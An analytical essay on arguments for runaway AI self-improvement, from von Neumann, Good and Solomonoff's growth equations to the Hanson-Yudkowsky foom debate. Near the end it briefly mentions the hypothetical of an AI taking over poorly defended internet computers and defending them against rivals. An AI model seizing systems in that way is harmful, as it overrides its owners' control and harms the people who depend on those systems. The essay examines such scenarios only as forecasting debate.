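*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi perfectly. The researchers gave the model one move at a time and took a vote among several replies. Majority voting makes errors rarer for models just as it does for clerks. The table gives the results of a simple majority vote if each reply has a 1% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent. (The real system used a more efficient voting rule.)

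| Replies per move | Chance that the vote is wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 70% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

Nine replies per move would mean about 9.4 million calls to the model. That is a lot of computation, but the number of replies needed per move rises slowly as the task gets longer, so reliability doesn't set a hard limit on the task's length.

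Voting fails if the model gets a step wrong more than half the time, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (2026), which tests long reasoning on the Tower and the checkers puzzle, separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in recording the resulting position. It also examines giving the model only the current position. Earlier errors then can't mislead the model, but it has no record to look back through if something has gone wrong.

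### A person with paper

People also make mistakes in long calculations, and have long used similar remedies. In the eighteenth century, the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne employed people to calculate tables for navigation. Two of them separately calculated the tables for the same month, and a third compared their results. Maskelyne dismissed two of these workers after finding that they had copied from each other, which made the comparison worthless. Comparing answers from copies of one AI model may miss errors too, because the copies may make the same mistakes even when they work separately.

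A check by a different method is less likely to repeat the original mistake. The child who multiplied 56,144 by 983 and got 55,189,552 can add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. The two starting numbers both give 2, and 2 × 2 is 4. The answer also gives 4, so it passes the check. This takes a few seconds and catches most single-digit errors, though it misses swapped digits.

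For a task like the Tower of Hanoi, a sensible person would write a short program and let a computer make the million moves. A language model with access to a computer can do the same, and its error rate per move then hardly matters. Step-by-step reliability matters more in work that nobody can reduce to a program, such as a long research project. But such work often has no single right answer at each step, which makes it harder to check by voting.

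## Mathematical arguments for runaway self-improvement

A machine that could carry out long research projects could also work on building better machines, which could build better ones still. Since the late 1940s, mathematicians and others have argued that this process might keep accelerating. That depends on how much each round of improvement helps the next, which most of them assumed rather than showed.

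### Von Neumann's critical size

Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it makes a bolt. But living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and some of today's animals are far more complicated than their distant ancestors. Von Neumann asked whether machines could do the same, and gave his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

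His design has three working parts. A constructor builds any machine from a description, a copier duplicates the description, and a controller runs the two in turn. If we give the assembly a description of itself, it builds a second assembly and attaches a copy of the description, so the offspring can reproduce too. If the description also covers an extra device, the offspring will contain that device and pass it on, which makes the offspring more complicated than its parent.

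According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann thought copying by itself was trivial, because crystals do it without growing in complexity. He wanted to find the minimum complexity from which more complexity can grow. *From Idea to Reality* describes his practical aim as getting automata complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes his conclusion that there is "a critical size" below which machines build simpler machines and above which the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

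The design shows that machines can build machines more complex than themselves, but not that they would do so quickly. Single-celled organisms were past the critical size more than three billion years ago, and their descendants took nearly all of that time to produce anything that could build a computer. Von Neumann also left open where a useful extra device would come from, so his claim depends heavily on what "properly arranged" means.

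### Good's argument

Good's answer was that an intelligent machine would design the improvements itself. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short enough to set out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
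4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The first step is a definition, hardly anyone would deny the second, and the third follows from the first two. The argument therefore depends on the fourth, Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, because a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself.

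The philosopher David Chalmers filled part of this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by arguing that a machine more intelligent than people could design one better than itself. People designed the first such machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument works as long as a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. It doesn't establish how large the improvements will be, and each could be much smaller than the last.

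Good also started from a machine that far surpasses every human at everything intellectual. Such a machine is already a superintelligence, so his explosion begins after the rise from human level to far above it. Chalmers starts from a machine only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human, so his argument covers that rise and is relevant to takeoff.

### Solomonoff's equations

Neither von Neumann nor Good worked out how long the process would take. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did. He supposed that engineers had built a machine about as good as a human computer scientist and could buy copies of it. The copies join the research community and help to make computers cheaper, so the same money buys more copies the next year. His model has three quantities:

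- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

The community's size, c, grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx, where R is the money spent per year and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. The percentage rate at which x grows is proportional to the size of the community, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733. With c at 1, this makes the price of computing halve every four years, roughly the rate at the time. When machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years.

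Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite after a finite time, however small R is. Solomonoff put this time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore delays this point by only about 17 years.

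He considered R = 0.1 a reasonable case. In 1985, hardware with the computing power of a human brain might have cost $10 million, and 10,000 such machines $100 billion. After forty more years of falling prices, the 10,000 machines would cost $100 million, and an AI project could spend $10 million a year. On these figures the community takes 5.3 years to double, so observers would see little sign of the later acceleration during the first five years. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, a hundred times after 10.9, and infinity about six weeks later.

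Solomonoff expected growth of at least a factor of 100 over the 11 years, but not a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. The critical assumption, he said, was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. So far that had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For the ones that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

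In his equations, he makes the stronger assumption that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research, equal to four years' work by the original community, no matter how many halvings have already happened. If later halvings are harder, a growing community may only just maintain the original rate of halving.

The community in this model gets bigger, but nothing in it becomes more intelligent. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that the model might be too conservative, because two scientists can exchange ideas only through words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

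### Computers that design faster computers

A simpler example appeared on the Extropians list in November 1996. Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" alone would let them outpace any increase in difficulty. He used Moore's law loosely to mean the observation that computing power doubles about every two years.

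Suppose that human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that they are replaced by AIs that are exactly as good and run on the computers they design. The AIs also need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, so the AIs finish infinitely many doublings within four years.

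Hanson replied the next day in two sentences. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the AIs experience them. The whole example depends on that premise, which requires the twentieth doubling to take no more research than the first.

If each doubling needs f times as much research as the one before, then after n doublings the next one needs f^n times the original research. The AIs by then work 2^n times as fast, so that doubling takes 2(f/2)^n calendar years. The last column of the table gives the time for ten doublings, which make the computers 1,024 times faster.

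| f | First four doublings, in years | Long-run result | Time to become 1,024 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | Infinite speed after 40 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth | 20 years |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth that keeps slowing down | 227 years |

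This process succeeds only if f is below 2, so Yudkowsky was wrong that it can outpace any task. Hanson worried that smarter beings might take longer to improve themselves. That corresponds to an f above 2, which the example does not rule out.

### Why an exponent of 1 is the dividing line

The same idea can be written as a growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the speed of the AIs, k sets the initial pace and p measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Each doubling of A multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by f, so the research needed grows as A^(log2 f). The AIs do research at speed A, so the time for a doubling grows as A^(log2 f − 1). Speed rises by A during that time, so the rate of growth is proportional to A divided by A^(log2 f − 1), which is A^(2 − log2 f). Therefore p = 2 − log2(f). When f is 1, 1.5, 2 or 3, p is 2, 1.42, 1 or 0.42 respectively.

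Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which shows why 1 is the dividing line. If p is above 1, this rate rises as the AIs get faster. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit in a finite time. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant, as with compound interest. If p is below 1, the rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last, though speed still grows without limit. In Gwern's version of Naam's model, where ability rises in a straight line, f is 4 and p is 0.

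Moravec (1999) reached the same equation in a different way. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* assumes that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is the ordinary Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, p is 2 and speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff's equation also behaves like p = 2 once the community is large. All three models thus assume that improvements don't get harder to find.

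Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) solved the equation for other exponents above 1. If the exponent p is 1 + 1/n, the solution reaches infinity after n units of time. That takes 10 units with an exponent of 1.1 and 100 units with 1.01. So any exponent above 1 eventually produces a mathematical singularity, but it may be a very long way off.

As the table shows, this dividing line is less informative about takeoff than it seems. Speed eventually becomes infinite with f at 1.9 and never does with f at 2, but the time needed for a thousandfold increase differs by only four years. The initial pace can matter more. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 weeks at f = 2 and a little over four years at f = 3. A hard takeoff therefore need not be explosive in the mathematical sense, and an explosive takeoff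 could last for decades.

Physical delays also prevent speed from becoming infinite. Suppose f is 1, but each new generation of chips takes a month to manufacture however fast its designers think. The doubling time then falls towards a month, so speed eventually grows by a factor of 4,096 a year, which is a hard takeoff on most people's definitions. If each generation requires a new factory that takes two years to build, each doubling takes at least two years.

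In November 1999, Finney objected on the list to Moravec's equations, arguing that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating more and more computers and people would waste effort. Hanson complained more generally that exercises like these try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Writing down an equation with a singularity in it is much easier than finding out whether p is above 1 in the real world, and none of these authors tried to measure p.

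### The exchange of 18 September 1998

Hanson tried to get that question answered during the list's discussion of Vinge. On 17 September 1998, he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant a sudden and very rapid expansion of the world economy, and asked Yudkowsky for his best argument. The next morning, Hanson quoted the longer version of the doubling example from Yudkowsky's web page and called it the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen.

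Hanson then asked whose work was supposed to set the doubling time. If it was everyone's, the model didn't fit history. Computers did not improve for most of the time that the human population was growing, and the tripling of the population since 1930 had not shortened doubling times to match. If it was computer researchers' work, doubling times should have fallen as their numbers grew over the previous half century, and he believed they hadn't. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

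If the number of researchers doubles each time computers double in speed, and the doubling time stays the same, then each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. That would put f at 2, which is the dividing line. If better computers also made each researcher more productive, f would be higher. Hanson had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. Economists have since tried to supply them by estimating the returns to research.

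His point about hiring is weaker against Yudkowsky's example than against Solomonoff's model. When a team doubles in size, its members may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. Doubling the speed at which they think makes neither problem worse, so they could well finish their thinking in half the time. Solomonoff's machines make progress by becoming more numerous, so the objection applies fully to them.

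Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, replied within two hours, disputing that "unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law. Engineers already used programs to lay out and simulate chips before building them, so each chip helped to design the next. He doubted that people could build current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. The feedback in Yudkowsky's example was therefore already happening, and it had produced exponential growth. Sullivan saw no reason why the next step, in which computers come up with the ideas too, should be explosive.

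The steady growth of the past is good evidence that feedback doesn't always cause an explosion. But in 1998 people still did part of the work, and their speed limited the whole process, just as waiting for experiments would limit a fast AI. The human limit goes away when machines do everything, so past growth doesn't show that growth would stay steady without people. It does suggest that later chips were harder to design than earlier ones.

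Yudkowsky answered about an hour after Sullivan and gave up the example as a realistic scenario. He now called it an illustration of positive feedback and a "least-case argument", meant to show that the human rate of progress is no longer a guide once AIs can influence the speed of progress. He added that positive feedback vastly speeds things up in every field that deals with it.

But positive feedback is not enough for an explosion, although it makes progress faster than it would otherwise have been. Every row of the table includes feedback. When f is 3, each generation of computers still helps to design the next, and growth still slows down.

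In the same message he predicted that, given as much computing power as a human brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He based these figures on his confidence in his own AI designs and on what he called an amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology, which he expected the AI to use to build new hardware very quickly. Neither the AI nor the nanotechnology existed. He did not derive the figures from the mathematics of the doubling example, which gives four years.

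Hanson replied that the example was still by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's pages. He asked whether anyone else found the case persuasive and, according to text Yudkowsky quoted in his next answer, called it "suggestive prose". Three days later Greg Burch suggested that nobody could do better until they understood what intelligence was. Hanson disagreed, saying there were plenty of reasonable ways to make the concept more precise.

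### Feedback through better software

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) offered a different argument, in which the AI becomes more intelligent without faster hardware. He distinguished an AI's power, the hardware it runs on, from its efficiency, how much intelligence its program gets out of that hardware. Power stays roughly fixed in the short term, but a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

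Suppose that each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain r times as large. If the first gain is 1 unit, the total is 1 + r + r² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 units if r is 0.5 and 10 units if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. This is another form of von Neumann's critical size, and Yudkowsky called the level at which it happens the Transcend Point.

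A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run, is an example of a low r. A compiler that can make programs faster can also make itself faster, but Yampolskiy suggests that it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing, for a total of about 24%.

The philosopher Max More expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky took this objection more seriously than any other. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could mark a universal bottleneck where an AI might also get stuck.

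Yudkowsky's main reply was that people don't wire their own brains. Genes and automatic processes in the developing brain do that, so the level of intelligence humans share may show where those processes stop producing improvements, but not where a mind that could rewrite itself would stop. He expected an AI to be stuck below the human level until it understood its own architecture, and then to pass us rapidly. If it did stall at our level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most.

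This answers More's evidence but doesn't put anything in its place. The argument needs r to reach 1 somewhere near the human level, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of it. He said himself that he attached "no great force" to his claim about where the last bottleneck would be. (Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed that all sides write down their expected returns as formal curves, so that history could prove some of them wrong.)

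### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the person who designed the first. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever for the argument to work, and Chalmers suggests that a hundred or so steps might be enough.

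He also described how it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better at designing new ones. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would then be more intelligent than its maker, as Good's argument requires, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point.

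These percentages make sense only if we can measure intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the conclusion. As Chalmers points out, if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Intelligences of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 grow exponentially, but their logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly. He replies that we should use only scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements don't tell us whether one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

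Progress in computer chess can look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, uses chess ratings to dispute Good's argument. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of the best programs rose in a straight line, even though computing power grew exponentially. But a lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. The straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in odds. Anyone who uses chess to argue for or against an explosion first has to explain why ratings or odds are the right measure.

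Chalmers's own solution does without a measure of general intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, such as programming skill. If other abilities we care about rise with it, they will explode too. In his example, this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The argument then depends on whether those other abilities do rise with programming skill. People who are good at one intellectual task are often good at others, but this need not be true of machines.

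The thesis also does not specify how long the explosion would take. To get a rapid one, Chalmers also assumes that the machines will run on much faster hardware than ours. If a machine can design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two subjective years, and this continues, both speed and intelligence become infinite within four years. All of the acceleration comes from the doubling of speed. If speed stayed constant, 49 generations would take 98 years.

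### Explosions of speed and of intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter thought that people had mixed up these two processes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks us to imagine a society of simulated people on a computer that keeps getting faster. If their surroundings speed up with them, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down, and they have the same thoughts they would have had anyway. People outside see an explosion of activity, but soon can't follow it well enough to tell whether the simulated people are becoming more intelligent.

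If the simulated people speed up and their surroundings don't, they can think longer about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve their decisions, but only up to a point, because they also receive less new information for each hour of thought.

Some tasks have a best possible performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never makes a mistake, so a faster computer won't help. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer can work it out in practice. Suppose a program's skill rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect play. Hutter notes that if we instead measure skill as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the values are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they go to infinity as the program approaches perfection. This is a real mathematical singularity, but it comes from the choice of scale.

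Intelligence in general may also have an upper limit. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on their scale no agent can score higher than AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully implement. An upper limit doesn't rule out superintelligence, since humans may score far below AIXI. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the limit, but he can't exclude it. He also allows that a tiny difference in score could decide which agent wins among those near the limit.

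A speed explosion might be enough to free Vinge's prisoner, but it would produce a mind that thinks better than ours only if the extra computing power improves the quality of thinking or the software improves. Hutter thought that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. Yudkowsky's argument about efficiency requires one, at least until the AI can improve its own hardware, but neither he nor Hutter had a proof.

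## Arguments from evolution and economic history

Nobody had measured how much one round of AI improvement would help the next, so people looked for past cases in which progress had sped up. Vinge and Yudkowsky relied mostly on the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors. Hanson relied mostly on economic history, in which the human economy had switched to much faster growth at least twice.

### From apes to people

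Vinge thought the rise of humans was the best analogy for what AI would do. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. A species that moves somewhere cold may need thousands of years to evolve thicker fur. A person can imagine several ways of sewing hides together, reject the bad ones and make a coat within a week. Vinge thought testing ideas mentally lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines that ran the same sort of simulation at much higher speeds to leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

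The analogy with evolution shows that a new way of finding improvements can be vastly faster than the old one. But people with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time their tools changed very slowly. Thinking was evidently not enough for rapid progress, even though it is thousands of times faster than evolution.

Yudkowsky used the same event to argue about brain design. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have been to the Moon while chimpanzees live in a shrinking range of African forest. If a modest change in a brain can make that much difference, a modest change in an AI might too. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this as the usual evidence for a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

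Hanson attributed the jump to culture. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not get to the Moon either. Once our ancestors could reliably copy each other's discoveries, knowledge built up over thousands of generations, and most of our present advantage over chimpanzees comes from that knowledge. On this account, a small change in the brain started the process, but building up the knowledge took the work of a very large number of people.

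We also can't use the comparison to estimate how long a takeoff would last. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, or roughly 250,000 generations ago. That many generations would take more than 60,000 years if each corresponds to a three-month AI training run, but only about six months if each corresponds to a code change that takes a minute to test.

### Hanson's growth modes

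Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to make a forecast from economic history. He used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back two million years. Nobody kept accounts for most of that period, but nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to the size of the economy. If the population rose from 10,000 to 4 million during the two million years before farming, it doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every 230,000 years.

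Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fitted the whole series well. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode. The table gives his preferred version, with the speed-ups calculated from his doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown |
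| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row, which the world economy has never reached, comes from the way Hanson combined the growth modes. He set world product at (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes. When a is 1, this is their sum. The larger a is, the sharper the switch between modes. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. So on this model the Industrial Revolution was only half finished in 2000, and growth had further to rise.

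Hanson then supposed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier three. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry lasted for as many doublings as brain growth had, the new mode would arrive around 2072. In one illustration, people first notice the change in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

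In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson explains what might cause this. Most innovations improve only one part of the economy, so even a spectacular one does little for the whole. Radical nanotechnology, for example, would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, which accounts for less than a tenth of American output. Human labour is different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A machine that could do most human jobs would remove the one shortage that affects the whole economy. Hanson thought the most likely such machine was a software copy of a human brain, so his forecast doesn't require a mind better than ours.

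Hanson was an unusual opponent of a fast takeoff because he also expected growth to accelerate sharply. He thought an economy that was doubling every 15 years would be doubling annually within about three years of the first clear signs of change, and would grow perhaps a million-fold in the two years after that. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much less about speed than about whether one project would produce this growth alone.

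### How far the growth modes can be trusted

Hanson called the result of his preferred model a "remarkably precise estimate", but the same paper contains another model that fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. That model adds up four exponential modes, including an extra period between farming and industry when the economy doubled every 58 years. The extra period makes two of the past jumps much smaller, and the forecast for the next doubling time then ranges from about two and a half weeks to four years.

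Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. World product grew by a factor of 37 in the following century. The four-mode model predicted 35, and his preferred model predicted 22. (The preferred model did get nearly the same 6.3-year doubling time from the shorter series, but put the transition 40 years later.)

We can also test his formula against more recent growth. By 2020, it implies, the world economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. Open Philanthropy reports that output in 2019 was twice what it had been in 2000, so the latest doubling took 19 years, and growth had not sped up towards the mode in which output doubles every 6.3 years.

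Without that faster mode, the weekly doubling times also need correcting. Hanson's 2008 article forecast a doubling time of between a week and a month, using the observed doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three months and three weeks. His range fits the older doubling time of about six years.

Three past jumps would be very little evidence for predicting the next one, even if every assumption behind the preferred model were right. If each jump is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, the chance that a fourth falls between the smallest and largest of the first three is only one in two. If we leave out animal brains, which aren't an economy, we have two jumps, and the chance that the next falls between them is one in three.

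We also don't know that the speed-ups come from one unchanging range. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* treats the 250-fold and 60-fold speed-ups as the start of a shrinking series, in which the next would be about 15-fold. The economy would then double every year rather than every week.

Economic growth may have been one long acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long successive doublings of world output have taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. A curve that accelerates this way, like Solomonoff's, becomes infinite on a definite date. Hanson's best fit, which had an average error of 10%, did so in 2004. A famous 1960 paper fitted the same kind of curve to population and got Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within a decade, and the doublings of output after 1975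 took 20 years or more.

Hanson's curves fit more closely partly because he could adjust more numbers in them. He had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and he calls the data on foragers and early farmers pretty poor in *Testing My Growth Model*. One participant in *does economic history point toward a singularity* says the data are so bad that we may learn no more from advanced statistics than from a verbal argument.

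By December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode of growth within a century. That seems fair, since growth has sped up enormously before and the last century's rate need not continue. But we can't tell from this history whether AI will cause the next speedup or how fast the economy would then grow.

### One project or the whole economy

The 2008 blog debate drew on both kinds of evidence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints that debate, along with a transcript of one they held in person at a New York trading firm in 2011. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) The motion at the trading firm was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and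 Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

Hanson began the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools that are good for improving each other. It plans to keep the improvements secret and repeat this cycle of improvement until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that such cycles are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

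His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The team didn't become radically productive by using its tools, even at improving the tools themselves.

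Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something comparable to the invention of brains, and that even farming was too low a standard. He thought Engelbart differed from the first humans mainly in how quickly the output of the process became an input to the next round. A mouse makes some of a programmer's work easier but doesn't change her brain. If pointing and typing take a tenth of her time, a perfect mouse that eliminated that time would raise her output by only 11%. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up the other nine-tenths as well.

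This explains well why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't establish that an AI would succeed. Hanson accepted that growth through one channel can open others and allow still more growth, and he pointed out that this had happened before. He saw the two of them as disagreeing about which earlier events resembled an AI that changes its own design, a question that more facts about Engelbart could not have settled.

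### A few deep insights or many small ones

One project could overtake the world only if it found most of the improvements itself. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and a large community of builders and users has to supply them. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled through time and seen a modern computer. Because he thought small insights mattered so much, Hanson was fond of Cyc, whose staff had spent 23 years entering millions of pieces of common sense by hand, but he didn't expect it to take off soon.

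Yudkowsky again answered by pointing to the human brain. Evolution got from apes to scientists without building millions of facts into the brain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at only about one letter in 80 where the two can be matched up, and most of those differences probably have no effect on the brain. So a short list of changes was enough to produce a mind that could learn the rest.

A newborn baby has all of those genetic changes but knows no physics. To learn it, she needs twenty years of teaching, which relies on discoveries that took centuries. The DNA comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that a general learner can be simple, and Hanson's view that it must learn a lot before it is useful.

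Modern language models combine elements of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. A transformer's design is short enough to describe in one paper, and the same design can learn law, chemistry and programming without developers entering the facts by hand, as Cyc's staff did. But training it takes an enormous amount of human writing and many computers, and thousands of engineers have contributed smaller improvements. Yudkowsky was closer on the generality of the design, while Hanson was closer on the scale of the effort and on projects paying for it by selling their products to everybody else.

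### How much rival teams share

Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if rivals can see what the leader is doing, use the same standards, buy parts from each other or own shares in each other. He saw leads getting smaller over history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much less over everyone else. Britain industrialised first, yet in 1870 it still produced only about 9% of the world's output. Hanson thought leads had shrunk mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

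Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and suggested several more. One was shared values. Engelbart had little reason to keep the mouse from fellow scientists, but two AI projects that want very different futures may refuse to help each other. Another was that computers, unlike designs, can't be shared. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

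The value of a lead also depends on how fast everyone is growing. If rivals can copy any discovery after three months, the leader in an economy that doubles every 15 years is about 1% ahead. If the leader's abilities instead double every two weeks, as Hanson thought the whole economy might, three months is six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times ahead. For Hanson's peaceful takeoff to stay widely shared, discoveries would have to leak to rivals faster as growth sped up.

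### The nuclear chain reaction

Yudkowsky often compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. In this comparison, k has the same role as r in his 1998 argument about better software.

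In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. As they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the neutron level repeatedly rose and then flattened. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, enough time for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

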